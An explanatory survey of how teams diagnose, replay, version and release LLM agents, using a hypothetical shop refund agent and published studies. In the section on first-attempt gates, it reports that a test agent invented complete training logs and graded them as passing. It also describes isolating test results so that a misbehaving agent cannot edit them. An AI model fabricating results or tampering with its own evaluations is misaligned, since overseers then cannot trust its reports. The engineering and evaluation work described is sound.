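Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause of a failure by asking what a correction would have changed. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Keep everything before step t, replace the action at step t with a correct one, and call the resulting run τ(t). Step t is a decisive error if

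Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0

If several steps are decisive, the earliest one is the cause, which here is step 2. Step 2 is decisive because looking up order 4417 would have led to a $180 refund that needed no approval. Step 4 is also decisive because the model could still have detected the mismatch between the espresso machine and the kettle. Step 6 is not decisive because even if the supervisor had approved, the shop would have refunded the wrong order.

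The definition is less clear for a run with two unrelated fatal mistakes, because correcting either one leaves the other in place, so no step would qualify. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by also correcting the later actions, but the agent might not really have taken those corrected actions. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lets the run continue after the correction, which is closer to what an engineer can test. Chance complicates both versions, since a corrected run may succeed only nine times in ten.

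Researchers also disagree about which mistakes to look for. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, look for the first failure from which the agent never recovers. They found that, in one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, the agent had overcome the failure at the marked step by switching to another tool. The run became unrecoverable only later, when the agent made up a fact about a file. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, label every error in a run. *DCFA* (2026) argues that the decisive error is the most useful target for a repair. That is reasonable for a single incident, but a team that looks only for decisive errors will overlook mistakes that are harmless in one run and may be decisive in the next.

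### Asking a model to find the mistake

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They were initially unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

The researchers then gave the runs to GPT-4o. When it read a whole run at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 8.7% of the time, averaged over the test conditions. When it judged the steps one by one, it found the right step 14.2% of the time, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on the longest runs, which had 93 to 130 steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that naming the agent is easier because each agent acts several times, so a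 prediction can have the right agent but the wrong step.

The predictions were more useful when totalled across many failures. In Magentic-One, a hand-built system with several specialised agents, all three methods tested correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A team with hundreds of failures could use such totals to decide which agent to examine first, even if it can't trust the diagnosis of any one run.

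TRAIL, a benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues, contains 148 OpenTelemetry traces with 841 labelled errors. The traces record agents answering research questions or repairing code, and a model has to identify the type and location of each error. In 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on the research traces and 5.0% on the coding traces. Length was part of the difficulty, as the coding traces averaged about 617,000 tokens and three of the eight models could not process the coding set. The researchers also provoked errors in the coding agent with extra instructions, such as limits on output length, so the mix of errors may differ from that in ordinary use.

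Today's models are much stronger than those in either study, but newer scores are hard to compare with the old ones because researchers have changed the test data. In 2026 Barke and colleagues relabelled 44 of the Magentic-One runs from Who&When, and their best configuration, which used GPT-5, found the critical step in 36.4% of them. *BLADE* (2026) uses a different benchmark, Who&When Pro, which covers three system designs and includes injected failures. Its researchers had to remove data left over from building the benchmark that revealed where the injected errors were.

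### Giving the judge a list of violations

AgentRx, a system by Barke and colleagues, collects evidence before a judge gives a verdict. A language model writes constraints based on the tool schemas, which describe each tool's inputs and outputs, and on any company policy. It then adds more at each step of the failed run, based on the task and on what has happened so far.

A constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then be true. For the refund agent, the guard might be "the model calls `lookup_order`" and the assertion "the order number appears in the customer's message". Ordinary code can check this constraint, while a language model checks vaguer ones, such as that a reply must agree with a tool's result. AgentRx logs every violation with its step number and the evidence for it. In the espresso machine run, the log would contain a violation at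 step 2, and perhaps another at step 4 for refunding an item the customer had not mentioned.

The judge receives the run, the log and a checklist of nine types of failure. It chooses the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure, and it can disregard a violation that did no harm. This table compares the same judge with and without the log, using GPT-5:

| Failed runs | Median steps | Critical step found, judge alone | Critical step found, with violations |
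|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service (τ-bench) | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud service incidents (Flash) | 3 | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 33 | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| Mixed runs from earlier benchmarks | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The log helped most on the retail tasks, perhaps because they come with a written policy. The paper also reports an average improvement of 75% over an adapted version of Zhang and colleagues' earlier method, but the table gives a better idea of what the violations add. They also raise the cost, from $0.05 per run for the judge alone to $0.18 for the cheaper version of AgentRx, which writes its constraints all at once. A person needed 20 to 24 minutes per run for the same job.

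A real violation can still mislead the judge if it is only a symptom of an earlier mistake. In one run, Magentic-One's coordinating agent wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned its next steps on that basis. AgentRx blamed a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51. A third of the retail failures happened because the agent lacked details about what the customer wanted, and AgentRx classified none of them correctly. Such a run may not break any rule until the agent can no longer recover.

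### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

Spectrum-based fault localisation is an older technique for ordinary programs. It uses many tests and ranks each piece of code by how often it runs in failed tests compared with successful ones. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to agents in a system called Famas, which reruns a failed task 20 times and compares the agents' actions.

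For the kettle complaint, the shop could make nine more runs with test copies of its order database and payment system. Suppose that four of the ten runs fail, counting the original. If F failed runs and P successful runs contain an action, its suspiciousness is

½ × [F / (all failed runs) + F / (F + P)]

The first fraction is high if the action appears in most failures, and the second is high if it seldom appears in successes.

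| Action | Failed runs (of 4) | Successful runs (of 6) | Suspiciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the notes | 4 | 6 | 0.70 |
| Look up order 4471 | 4 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Ask a supervisor | 3 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Reply to the customer | 4 | 6 | 0.70 |

The wrong lookup ranks first only narrowly, because in one successful run the model made the same mistake, noticed that the order was for an espresso machine and looked again. If it had recovered in a second run, the lookup's score would have dropped to 0.83, and the request to the supervisor would have ranked first. The formula measures correlation, so it can rank a symptom above a cause from which the agent sometimes recovers. If every rerun fails, there are also no successful runs to compare with the failures.

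Famas starts from this formula, which testers call Kulczynski2. Before Famas can count anything, a language model has to decide which differently worded log entries describe the same action. Famas then raises the score of actions that are typical of an agent or that occur repeatedly in the failed run. At the setting the researchers used, an action that occurs twice in the failed run gets about 7.6 times the score it would otherwise have. If the refund agent had asked the supervisor twice, that request would have ranked far above the wrong lookup.

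The adjustments helped on Who&When, where Famas identified the right action in 29.3% of runs, compared with 21.2% for the plain formula and 19.7% for the best of Zhang and colleagues' methods. Nearly all of its advantage over those methods came from runs of Magentic-One, which often repeats a failed search. Famas also has a slightly easier task, because it treats repeated occurrences of an action as one candidate, whereas the other methods have to name a step. A diagnosis took 105 minutes on average, mostly for rerunning the task and processing the logs.

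### Following dependencies backwards

Another approach starts from the visible error and works backwards through everything that could have contributed to it. *AgentTrace* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) turns a log into a graph whose nodes are actions. An edge connects two actions if the same agent performed them one after the other, if one agent sent a message to another, or if one action used data that the other produced. AgentTrace collects the actions that lead to the error and ranks them with a weighted score.

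In the espresso machine run, the data edges lead from the refused refund to the lookup result and then to the wrong order number. The edges between consecutive actions are less informative. In a system with one agent, they connect every step to the next, so the search collects all the earlier steps and only the ranking narrows them down. A log also can't show which parts of its input a model used, since each model call normally receives the whole conversation so far.

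AgentTrace ranked the true cause first in 94.9% of 550 test cases, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4, and took 0.12 seconds per case without using a language model. But the cases were artificial runs of 8 to 15 steps, which Wang generated from templates. Each had one inserted bug, at step 2 or 3 in 60% of cases. A version of AgentTrace that used only the position of each step still scored 87.3%, whereas one that used only the content scored 28.7%. Wang argues that early mistakes do disproportionate damage in real systems too, and the full version was still 92.7% accurate for bugs at step 7 or later. Even so, the result may depend heavily on regularities in the templates, and Wang has not yet tested the method on traces from live systems.

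### Changing one step and rerunning the rest

Delta debugging, another technique from ordinary software, narrows down a fault by changing part of a failing case and running it again. To test a suspected cause in an agent's run, a developer keeps the recorded steps up to the suspected mistake, corrects that step and lets the agent continue live. The developer also has to restore the order database and the ledger to their state at that moment.

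Suppose the shop tries ten continuations of the espresso machine run for each change:

| Change | Successful continuations (of 10) |
|---|---|
| None (continue after the lookup of order 4471) | 2 |
| Look up order 4417 instead | 9 |
| The supervisor approves | 0 |

The row without a change is necessary because the agent's behaviour varies, so the developer could otherwise mistake a lucky second attempt for a successful correction. In this example, correcting the lookup raises the success rate from about 20% to about 90%, which is strong evidence that the faulty lookup caused the failure.

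If no step looks obviously wrong, the developer can restart the run several times from its midpoint. If most continuations succeed, the fatal mistake came later, and if most fail, it came earlier. Halving the remaining part each time would locate the mistake in a 36-step run after about six checks, which takes 60 partial runs if each check uses ten continuations. This works only if the chance of success drops sharply at one step. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) cites several systems that edit a recorded run to find the cause of a failure, including DoVer and REFLECT.

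### Replaying an incident against new code

After a repair, the recorded run can also serve as a regression test. Chawla and Koul's system, Chronicle, makes a record each time an agent calls a model, calls a tool or decides which step comes next. Each record includes the input, the output, and details such as the model's version and settings. Chronicle removes secrets before storing anything, and it numbers the records, so the second model call in a run might be `agent[2]`.

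Chronicle can replay a whole run from the record without calling a model, which tests the code between the boundaries. It can also run selected boundaries live with new code and take the rest from the record. One of its test incidents is a refund agent that bases the amount on the order number, as if the shop paid $4,417 for order 4417. The developer adds a limit to the refund tool and replays the incident:

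| Recorded call | In the replay |
|---|---|
| The model requests a refund of $4,417 | Taken from the record |
| The refund tool handles the request | Live, with the new code and a test payment system |
| The model writes its reply | Live |

The test passes if the tool refuses the payment. The bad request comes from the record, so the test reproduces it every time. If the developer also took the tool's result from the record, the test would be useless, because the replay would return the old payment whatever the new code did.

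The new code may also make a call that the record lacks. Suppose the repaired tool looks up the order a second time to check its price. If the replay takes lookups from the record and the original run contained only one, Chronicle stops with an error. It also stops if the new run makes fewer recorded calls than the original. The developer then has to check the change and record the incident again. A replay tool could instead return a controlled error to the agent or let the call through (The Daily AI in Testing Briefing, 2026). The error would be a new input that may change what the model does next. Letting the call through is reasonable for a lookup in a copy of the database, but not for a payment.

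Chronicle counts calls but doesn't check their order. If new code looks up a customer's two orders in the opposite order, each lookup will get the other's result without warning. Chronicle also can't yet reproduce an exception from the record, so the shop couldn't use it to replay the payment timeout behind the double refund. Replay is also less useful for testing a new prompt. If the agent now asks for a photograph, the record contains no answer from the customer, so someone has to supply one. The model's new decisions also vary from run to run, so the shop needs repeated live runs to measure them.

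Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six short incidents that they wrote themselves, with simulated models. In all six, the test failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. They also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and the tests detected 51 of them. None of the other 141 allowed the recorded unsafe action, and most could not affect the recorded case because each recording covers only one input. For example, replaying the $4,417 refund would not show whether a limit of $200 also blocks a refund of exactly $200.

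### From a diagnosis to a repair

Even after correctly diagnosing a failure, developers still have to choose a fix. To stop the refund agent from looking up the wrong order, the shop could add an instruction to the prompt, make the harness compare the order number with the customer's message, or use a different model. The check in the harness would block the recorded mistake, but the shop would need new live runs to find out whether the agent then looks up the right order.

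Most studies of failure location do not go this far and measure only whether the predicted location matches a label. The experts who labelled Who&When read the runs and checked the websites that the agents had visited, so they had to judge what a correction would have achieved. Injected faults have a known location, but they may be simpler than natural ones. Each of Wang's cases contains a single bug, whereas 68% of the Magentic-One runs that Barke and colleagues examined contain at least two failures.

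Liu and colleagues tested a monitor on coding agents and provided some of the rare evidence that acting on a detected problem helps, but the monitor responded to problems during a run and did not repair the agent for later runs. To test repair more directly, researchers could give developers, or an automatic repair system, a step chosen by a diagnostic tool, by experts or at random, and then compare the repaired agents' pass rates on new tasks. If the tool's choices led to repairs as good as the experts' choices did, its low agreement with the experts' labels would matter much less.

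## Recording and pinning the version of an agent

Each repair to the refund agent creates a new version. To find out whether the repair worked, the shop has to compare runs of the old and new versions, so it needs to know which version produced each trace. A version control system such as Git stores every state of the code under its own identifier, but an agent's behaviour also depends on things that developers often keep elsewhere. InfoQ's *From Prompts to Production*, a practitioner's guide, recommends versioning prompts, tool descriptions, policies, the format of the agent's memory and the evaluation data.

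### The refund agent's manifest

A manifest is a file that lists the exact version of every part of a system. The refund agent's might look like this:

```
agent         refund_agent, version 31
model         claude-sonnet-5-5, API version 2026-10-21
              at most 2,000 output tokens
              retires no sooner than 2027-09-28
prompt        refund_prompt.md, hash 9c41e7
tools         lookup_order 2.3, issue_refund 4.0, write_note 1.2
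              schemas, hash 51b0aa
permissions   read orders; read and write notes
              pay up to $200 without approval
skills        damaged_goods.md, hash e07d32
retrieval     shop policies, index built 2026-11-28
memory        notes as of 2026-12-01 06:00
control code  commit 7fa2c9
judge         claude-opus-5-5, prompt hash 3be8f1
suite         refund_suite 12
```

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so changing even one character of the prompt changes its hash. A skill is a stored instruction document or program that the agent can load when needed. The retrieval index is a searchable copy of the shop's policies.

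Changing the judge or the evaluation suite can change the agent's measured pass rate without changing what the agent does. If that rate falls from 91% to 86% in the week the shop changes its judge, the agent may be no worse.

The harness should write the manifest's version number into every trace. If complaints begin with version 31, a developer can compare its manifest with version 30's and, if only the prompt differs, test the two prompts against each other. If the prompt, a tool and the model all changed, separating their effects could require testing up to eight combinations. Memory changes too often for one manifest entry to describe it, so each trace also has to record which notes the run read.

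Software should generate the manifest from the live configuration. AWS warns that manual edits in individual environments make development, staging and production diverge, and a handwritten manifest would not include those edits.

### Why a model name may not pin a model

Some model names are aliases, which a vendor can point at a different model. OpenAI moved `chat-latest` to a new snapshot on June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026, according to its *Changelog*, and it recommends other names for production use. Google Cloud offers aliases that move automatically to each new stable Gemini model. Developers can't always recognise an alias by its form. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` points to the latest dated snapshot of that version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` permanently identifies one snapshot.

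Even a fixed snapshot can behave differently when the vendor changes the software around it. Anthropic keeps the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) constant for each model ID, but may update the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. On September 25, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. It kept both names and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. If the refund agent had used one of these models to judge photographs of broken kettles, its decisions could have changed that day even though its manifest had not. The shop therefore needs to record the time of each run as well as the manifest, and to measure the hosted model regularly.

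Vendors also retire models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and requests to a retired model fail. On September 30, 2026, the company announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give only about two weeks for previews. If the shop pins a model, it can choose when to switch within the notice period, but it must switch before the model is retired. It should test the old and new models on the same suite while both are available, because afterwards it will have only stored traces of the old one.

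A new model may not accept the old one's settings. The latest version of Anthropic's API rejects any request that sets the temperature, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not support custom temperatures. A team that set the temperature to 0 to reduce variation in its tests can't do so with either.

### Contracts for a model that someone else updates

A vendor's benchmark scores don't show whether a new model still writes refund requests that the shop's harness can parse. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that each customer write a "production contract" with its own measurable requirements. The customer then groups its tests by risk and sets a threshold for each group, so that a better average can't hide a failure in one of them. In the paper's example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, follow the required JSON format (structured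 text that programs can parse) every time and commit no security violations. If a model update misses a threshold, the customer reviews it before adopting it, which is a form of release gate.

Chishti and colleagues tried this on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, with 25 prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output. Many of the regressions were in the format of the output. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and Haiku 3.5 added explanations to answers that should have contained only code. Such a change can break an agent even if the model's decision is right. If the refund agent's model put its request inside an extra object, a harness that reads the amount from the top level would not find it.

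In another case, Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test, but the next day the function failed a test for safe encoding. The researchers suspect the vendor had changed its servers. Chance is also a plausible explanation, since any of the study's 25 prompts could have produced a pass followed by a failure. The researchers ran each prompt only three to five times, by hand, through a web interface that does not show exact version identifiers. Even five passes in five runs would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true pass rate as low as 55%. The study is more useful as a list of regressions to test for than as an estimate of how common they are.

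Better evidence that a hosted model can change silently comes from Anthropic's own account of three bugs in August 2025, which Chishti and colleagues cite. The bugs included routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, although the interface that customers used had not changed.

### Small edits to a prompt

Version control shows which words of a prompt have changed, but a short edit can have wide effects. *Managed Agents tutorial* (Nowicki, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends support tickets to one of four teams. The first version routed 19 of 20 test tickets correctly. Nowicki then added a rule that any ticket mentioning API usage, rate limits, quotas or request volume should go to the API team. Correctly routed billing tickets fell from four out of five to two, since customers who pay by usage also mention usage when they ask about a bill. The rule didn't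 help with API tickets, which the first version had already routed perfectly. Five billing tickets are too few to rule out chance, but the explanation is plausible, and returning to the first version restored the score of four.

The platform in this example stores prompts on Anthropic's servers and gives each update a new version number. Anyone with a key to the workspace can update a prompt without review, and callers that don't specify a version get the newest one in their next session. Nowicki therefore recommends that production systems always specify a version and that reviewers approve any change to the specified version. The shop should also keep its own copy of the prompt, because a vendor can close the service that stores it. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts to shut down on November 30, 2026, and told customers to move them into their application code.

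### Rolling back memory

Suppose version 31 of the refund agent writes 400 notes in three days, and 30 of them wrongly state that every kettle of one model is faulty. If the shop restores the notes from before the release, it also loses the 370 accurate ones. One of those notes might record that the shop has already agreed to replace the kettle from order 4417, and without that note the agent could offer the customer a second remedy.

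To avoid this, the shop needs a history of each note. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store that saves a separate version after every change and records which session made it. A developer can find the notes written by sessions that ran version 31, then correct only the false ones. The store has no command for restoring everything at once, so the developer has to retrieve each old text and write it back. The developer can make each write conditional on the note's current hash, so that it fails if an agent has changed the note in the meantime. Anthropic keeps the recent versions of current notes indefinitely but may delete other versions after 30 days, so a team that needs a longer history has to export it.

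Searching by session can still miss errors that have spread. After the shop returns to version 30, a new run might read a false note about kettles and write another note based on it. The session's event record includes the agent's reads as well as its writes, so a developer can look for later runs that used the false note. If agents also rewrite their own prompts or skills, those need the same kind of history.

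To remove a customer's personal data, the shop can erase the text of an old note but keep the record of who changed the note and when. It can then no longer replay a run with the original note unless it has another copy.

### Updates that arrive during a run

A customer might report a broken kettle on Monday and send a photograph on Wednesday. If the shop releases version 31 of its agent on Tuesday, it has to decide which version will finish the conversation. Under the new version's rules, the agent might refuse a refund it promised on Monday.

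Anthropic faced this problem with its Research system, whose agents can be partway through long searches when an update arrives. According to Ge and colleagues, the team ran the old and new versions side by side and gradually moved traffic to the new one, which let existing runs continue. Some platforms now handle this separately for each session. OpenAI copies an agent's saved settings into each new session, so later edits to the saved agent don't affect existing sessions. Alibaba Cloud locks each session to the version that was current when the session began.

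These protections have exceptions. Since October 30, OpenAI has let developers replace the tools in an existing session, and Anthropic's *Update Session* describes a similar option. One run can therefore use two sets of tools, so its trace should record when the tools changed.

The two versions may also share a memory and an order database, so the old version must be able to read whatever the new one writes. If the old version has a dangerous fault, the shop shouldn't let it finish open conversations. The shop could disable the refund tool for that version and pass those conversations to staff.

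### Reviewing what an agent may do

Suppose a developer raises the refund agent's approval limit from $200 to $500 and gives it access to customers' stored card details. In version control, these may look like two small edits in different files. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a record that makes such changes easier to review. The record extends the software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's packages, to list the agent's tools and their side effects, its credentials, the data and memory it can reach, the actions that need approval, and what it logs. It can identify prompts by their hashes, so a company doesn't have to reveal their text. A program compares the records of two versions and lists the differences for a reviewer.

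Dutta and Moharir wrote records for 13 open-source agents and made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or making memory last longer. The program identified every change correctly. This was an easy test because the researchers edited the records themselves, so it couldn't show whether a record matches the agent that is actually running. They acknowledge that incomplete records can hide risks. They also found that seven of the 13 agents combined high autonomy with high-risk tools. Average scores for whether investigators could reconstruct an incident were low, ranging from 21 out of 100 for agents that retrieve documents to 35 for coding agents.

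Recording a change doesn't prevent it. If a reviewer overlooks the new $500 limit, the agent will still use it. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes an inventory that allows an agent to run only while it is listed as validated. An agent can lose that status automatically if its vendor changes the model version or if an agent it depends on fails a check. In a simulation with 17 agents, one agent's failure blocked the six that depended on it, directly or indirectly, and left the other ten running.

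With automatic blocking, a false alarm stops a working agent. The shop might therefore block any new payment permission until someone approves it, but only record a change in the wording of a reply. The manifest's $200 limit has no effect unless the harness or the payment system enforces it.

### What rollback can and cannot undo

The shop rolls back the refund agent by sending new conversations to the previous version. This quickly removes a bad prompt if everything in the old manifest still works. A version that uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 can no longer run on Anthropic's API, and an older version may not be able to read notes in a newer format, so the shop should check that the previous version still runs before releasing the next one.

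Rollback also does not undo the agent's external actions. If version 31 has paid 40 refunds twice, returning to version 30 prevents further duplicates, but the 40 customers still have the extra money. The shop then needs compensating actions, which offset the earlier ones.

| What the faulty version did | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Paid a refund twice | Recover the second payment | Fees, and money that customers don't return |
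| Refused a valid refund | Pay it and apologise | A customer who has already gone elsewhere |
| Promised payment too early | Send the correct date | Costs from relying on the first date |
| Sent one customer's address to another | Tell the affected customer and ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient may still know the address |

To find the affected payments, the shop needs the agent's version number next to each refund in its ledger. The script that recovers duplicate payments also has to be safe to rerun, because if it stops halfway and someone restarts it, it could charge some customers twice. The shop can prevent this by giving each recovery its own identifier and having the payment system reject any identifier it has already processed. The same check on refunds would stop the agent from paying a refund again when a conversation is restarted.

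The shop can make some actions easier to undo by delaying them. If it holds each refund for an hour before paying, it can cancel any mistaken refunds it discovers in that time, but every customer waits an hour longer.

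## Continuous integration and staged release

Suppose customers complain that the refund agent's replies are too long, and a developer adds one line to its prompt: "Keep every message under 40 words." The replies get better. But the agent also writes to supervisors for approval of refunds above $200, and in 40 words it tends to leave out the evidence of damage, so supervisors start to refuse valid refunds. Conversations about refunds above $200 make up 5% of the total, and their pass rate falls from 90% to 60%. The shop could roll the prompt back, but it would rather find the fault before customers notice it.

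The automatic checks in an agent's continuous integration range from free to very expensive, so a team can run them in order of cost, starting with the cheapest, and stop at the first failure.

| Stage | What goes in | What blocks the change | What slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static checks | The edited prompt and the manifest | A misspelled tool name or an empty placeholder | Any effect on the model's choices |
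| Harness tests | The code, with scripted model replies | A longer prompt that pushes order details out of the input | Poor decisions by the real model |
| Replay | Recorded runs, with the model live at chosen steps | The return of a past mistake | Conversations that leave the recorded path |
| Small live suite | Ten test conversations | Four or more failures | Anything short of a collapse |
| Full statistical suite | Hundreds of runs, grouped by risk | A significant fall overall or in one group | Complaints unlike those in the suite |
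| Shadow traffic | Copies of real customers' messages | Decisions that reviewers judge worse than the current version's | Reactions of customers and supervisors |
| Staged release | 1% of new conversations, then more | More errors, refusals or transfers to staff | Small or delayed harm |
| Comparison on real users | Customers assigned to a version at random | Lower satisfaction or more repeat complaints | Harm to groups too small to measure |

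The 40-word rule passes the static checks and the harness tests, as almost any change of wording would. Replay is the shop's first real chance to catch the problem. The shop can take a recorded run up to the point where the agent asked for approval, then have the model write that request again under the new prompt. This takes one model call, and a judge can check whether the request still mentions the damage. The test works only if the shop has stored such a run and thought to check that step.

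The small live suite will probably miss the fault, because ten tests drawn at random from ordinary conversations have a 60% chance of including no refund above $200. A limit of four failures also often misses smaller declines. It stops an agent whose pass rate has fallen from 90% to 50% about 83% of the time, but stops one whose rate has fallen to 80% only 12% of the time.

A full suite can catch the fault if refunds above $200 form a separate group with its own threshold. *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a change to a document-processing agent that raised its average score by 2 points but lowered its score on long documents by 11. Only the tests of unusual cases revealed the drop. The paper's evaluation system, also called AgentEval, compares two versions on the same cases with a bootstrap test, which resamples the cases many times to estimate how much the difference could vary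 by chance. It also compares the result with the suite's past variation.

Teams can supplement their recorded test conversations by simulating customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a paper on agents at the digital bank Nubank, uses one model to play a customer from a card that gives a name, city, problem and tone. Another model simulates the results of the agent's tool calls and must keep them consistent within a conversation. These simulated results may be tidier than those from a real order system.

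### Counting only the first attempt

Many pipelines rerun a failed test automatically, because the cause may be a lost connection. Reruns make the tests less strict when the system being tested is an agent. If the agent passes a test 70% of the time and the pipeline allows two reruns, the change gets through 97% of the time. AI in Testing Daily's *Trace-Aware Baseline Regression and Credential Isolation for AI Agents* (2026) recommends no retries in the job that runs the agent. It also puts a free syntax check before that job and free reporting after it, each in a separate job. Only the reporting job can write to the page where developers review the change, so an agent that misbehaves during a test can't edit its own results there.

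An agent can also retry a failed step within one run. Suppose the shop's skill for damaged goods tells the agent to call `get_order`, but the tool is named `lookup_order`. The call fails, the agent corrects the name in its copy of the skill, and the customer gets the refund. A check of the outcome passes, but the skill in the shop's repository is still wrong, and the next run may not recover.

Anand, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AEVAL*, call this self-correction bias. Their system, built at NVIDIA, tests a skill whenever a developer proposes a change to it. AEVAL records the conditions the result must meet before the run produces any output. One agent then uses the skill, and a separate grader with read-only access checks the transcript and output files. If a condition was met only because the first agent repaired something, the grader marks it as failed. Only the first-attempt pass rate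 determines whether the change passes the gate.

In one trial, the researchers used an image segmentation skill that contained wrong action names, such as `segment_train` where the software expected `train`. An ordinary evaluation let the agent fix the names and reported a 100% pass rate. AEVAL recorded three errors and two repairs, marked the conditions for the skill's own settings as failed, and suggested the correct names to the developer.

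AEVAL retries when the environment fails, for example when a cluster of processors is unreachable. Before the researchers banned simulated results, the agent sometimes responded to such failures by inventing complete training logs and grading them as a pass. The ban is only an instruction, so a model could still break it. A retry rule also needs a limit, since the agent may have caused the failure. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate servers, retries a run only if the fault occurs before the agent starts work. If an agent later cuts off its own network connection, the benchmark grades it on the checks it then fails.

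The strictness of such a gate depends partly on the model behind it. Anand and colleagues ran the same workflow three times with a Claude-based agent and three times with a GPT-based one. Both agents found the same underlying problems, but the Claude-based agent marked 41% of its suggested fixes as serious enough to block the change, while the GPT-based agent marked 82%. Six runs are too few to establish how large the difference usually is, but a team that changes its grading model should expect the gate's strictness to change.

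The first-attempt rule suits a test of a skill better than a test of the whole agent, because a customer whose refund arrives after a failed lookup has still received good service. The shop could judge the skill by its first-attempt rate and the service by the final outcome, and keep the two figures separate.

### Four months of alerts

There is little evidence of how these gates perform in daily use. Guo and colleagues ran AgentEval for four months with three teams and 18 engineers, from September 2025 to January 2026. AgentEval scores each step of a run with a judge and traces a bad step back to the earlier steps it depended on. In 342 evaluation runs, it raised 23 alerts before release. The teams classified eight as genuine regressions, 12 as borderline and three as false positives.

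The paper's summary counts all 23 as detected regressions, which is generous, since only about one in three alerts revealed a clear regression. The alerts may still be worthwhile if each takes minutes to dismiss. In one real regression, a developer replaced a structured instruction in a customer-service prompt with free-form text. The agent then began to fill in account lookups badly, and the team reverted the change within hours. The triage covers only the alerts, so it can't show how many regressions the suite missed. In a separate simulation of 18 updates, AgentEval found 94% of the regressions.

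The findings also led to 14 changes to the agents' configuration. One team learned that 23% of its customer-service agent's failures came from a bug that cut off retrieved policy text, and fixing it lowered the failure rate by 8 points. Over the whole pilot, that agent's failure rate fell from 31% to 18%, and a data-analysis agent's fell from 27% to 15%. Both agents' rates come from the evaluation suite, and the pilot had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The median time to find a cause fell from 4.2 hours to 22 minutes, but the earlier figure comes from engineers' recollections and the later one from logs that start at the alert.

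### Comparing versions on real customers

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three ways to use live traffic. In shadow mode, the new version runs alongside the current one, but customers see only the current version's replies. A canary deployment (another name for staged release) sends the new version a growing share of traffic. An A/B test splits traffic between two versions and compares the results.

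A shadow copy of the refund agent must not pay anyone, write notes or contact supervisors, so the shop has to replace the tools that do these things with stand-ins. Shadow traffic shares a limitation of replay, because the customer answers only the current version's messages. The shop can therefore compare only what each version would do next in that conversation.

Real customers react to the agent in an A/B test, but the shop has to keep the versions apart. It should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to a version, because someone who complains twice might otherwise get both. The two versions should also have separate notes. If the new version writes a false note about kettles and the old one reads it, both get worse and the comparison shows no difference. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports on a commercial product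 that compares agent versions on production traffic, so that teams don't have to rely only on fixed test sets.

The most detailed published results come from Nubank, in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026). Calibrated judges first score a new version on real or simulated conversations. If it does at least as well as the current version, it gets between 1% and 5% of traffic while the team watches satisfaction, errors and transfers to staff. The team tests new models the same way as new prompts. When it moved the card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up customer data before it replied, because it had no explicit instruction to look it up. The team fixed this by adding that instruction.

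The bank scores satisfaction by asking customers, just after a conversation, how likely they are to recommend the service. The self-service rate is the share of problems solved without staff. All figures are in percentage points.

| Agent | Gain in satisfaction | Gain in self-service | Satisfaction compared with expert staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
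| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |

These gains reflect changes to the agents more than the process that tested them. The baseline for card delivery could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to staff, whereas later versions could track and reissue cards. The two measures also need to be read together, because an agent can raise its satisfaction score by passing every difficult customer to a person. Both rose in four of the five deployments, and Gupta and colleagues attribute the fall in the fifth to temporary failures of model requests.

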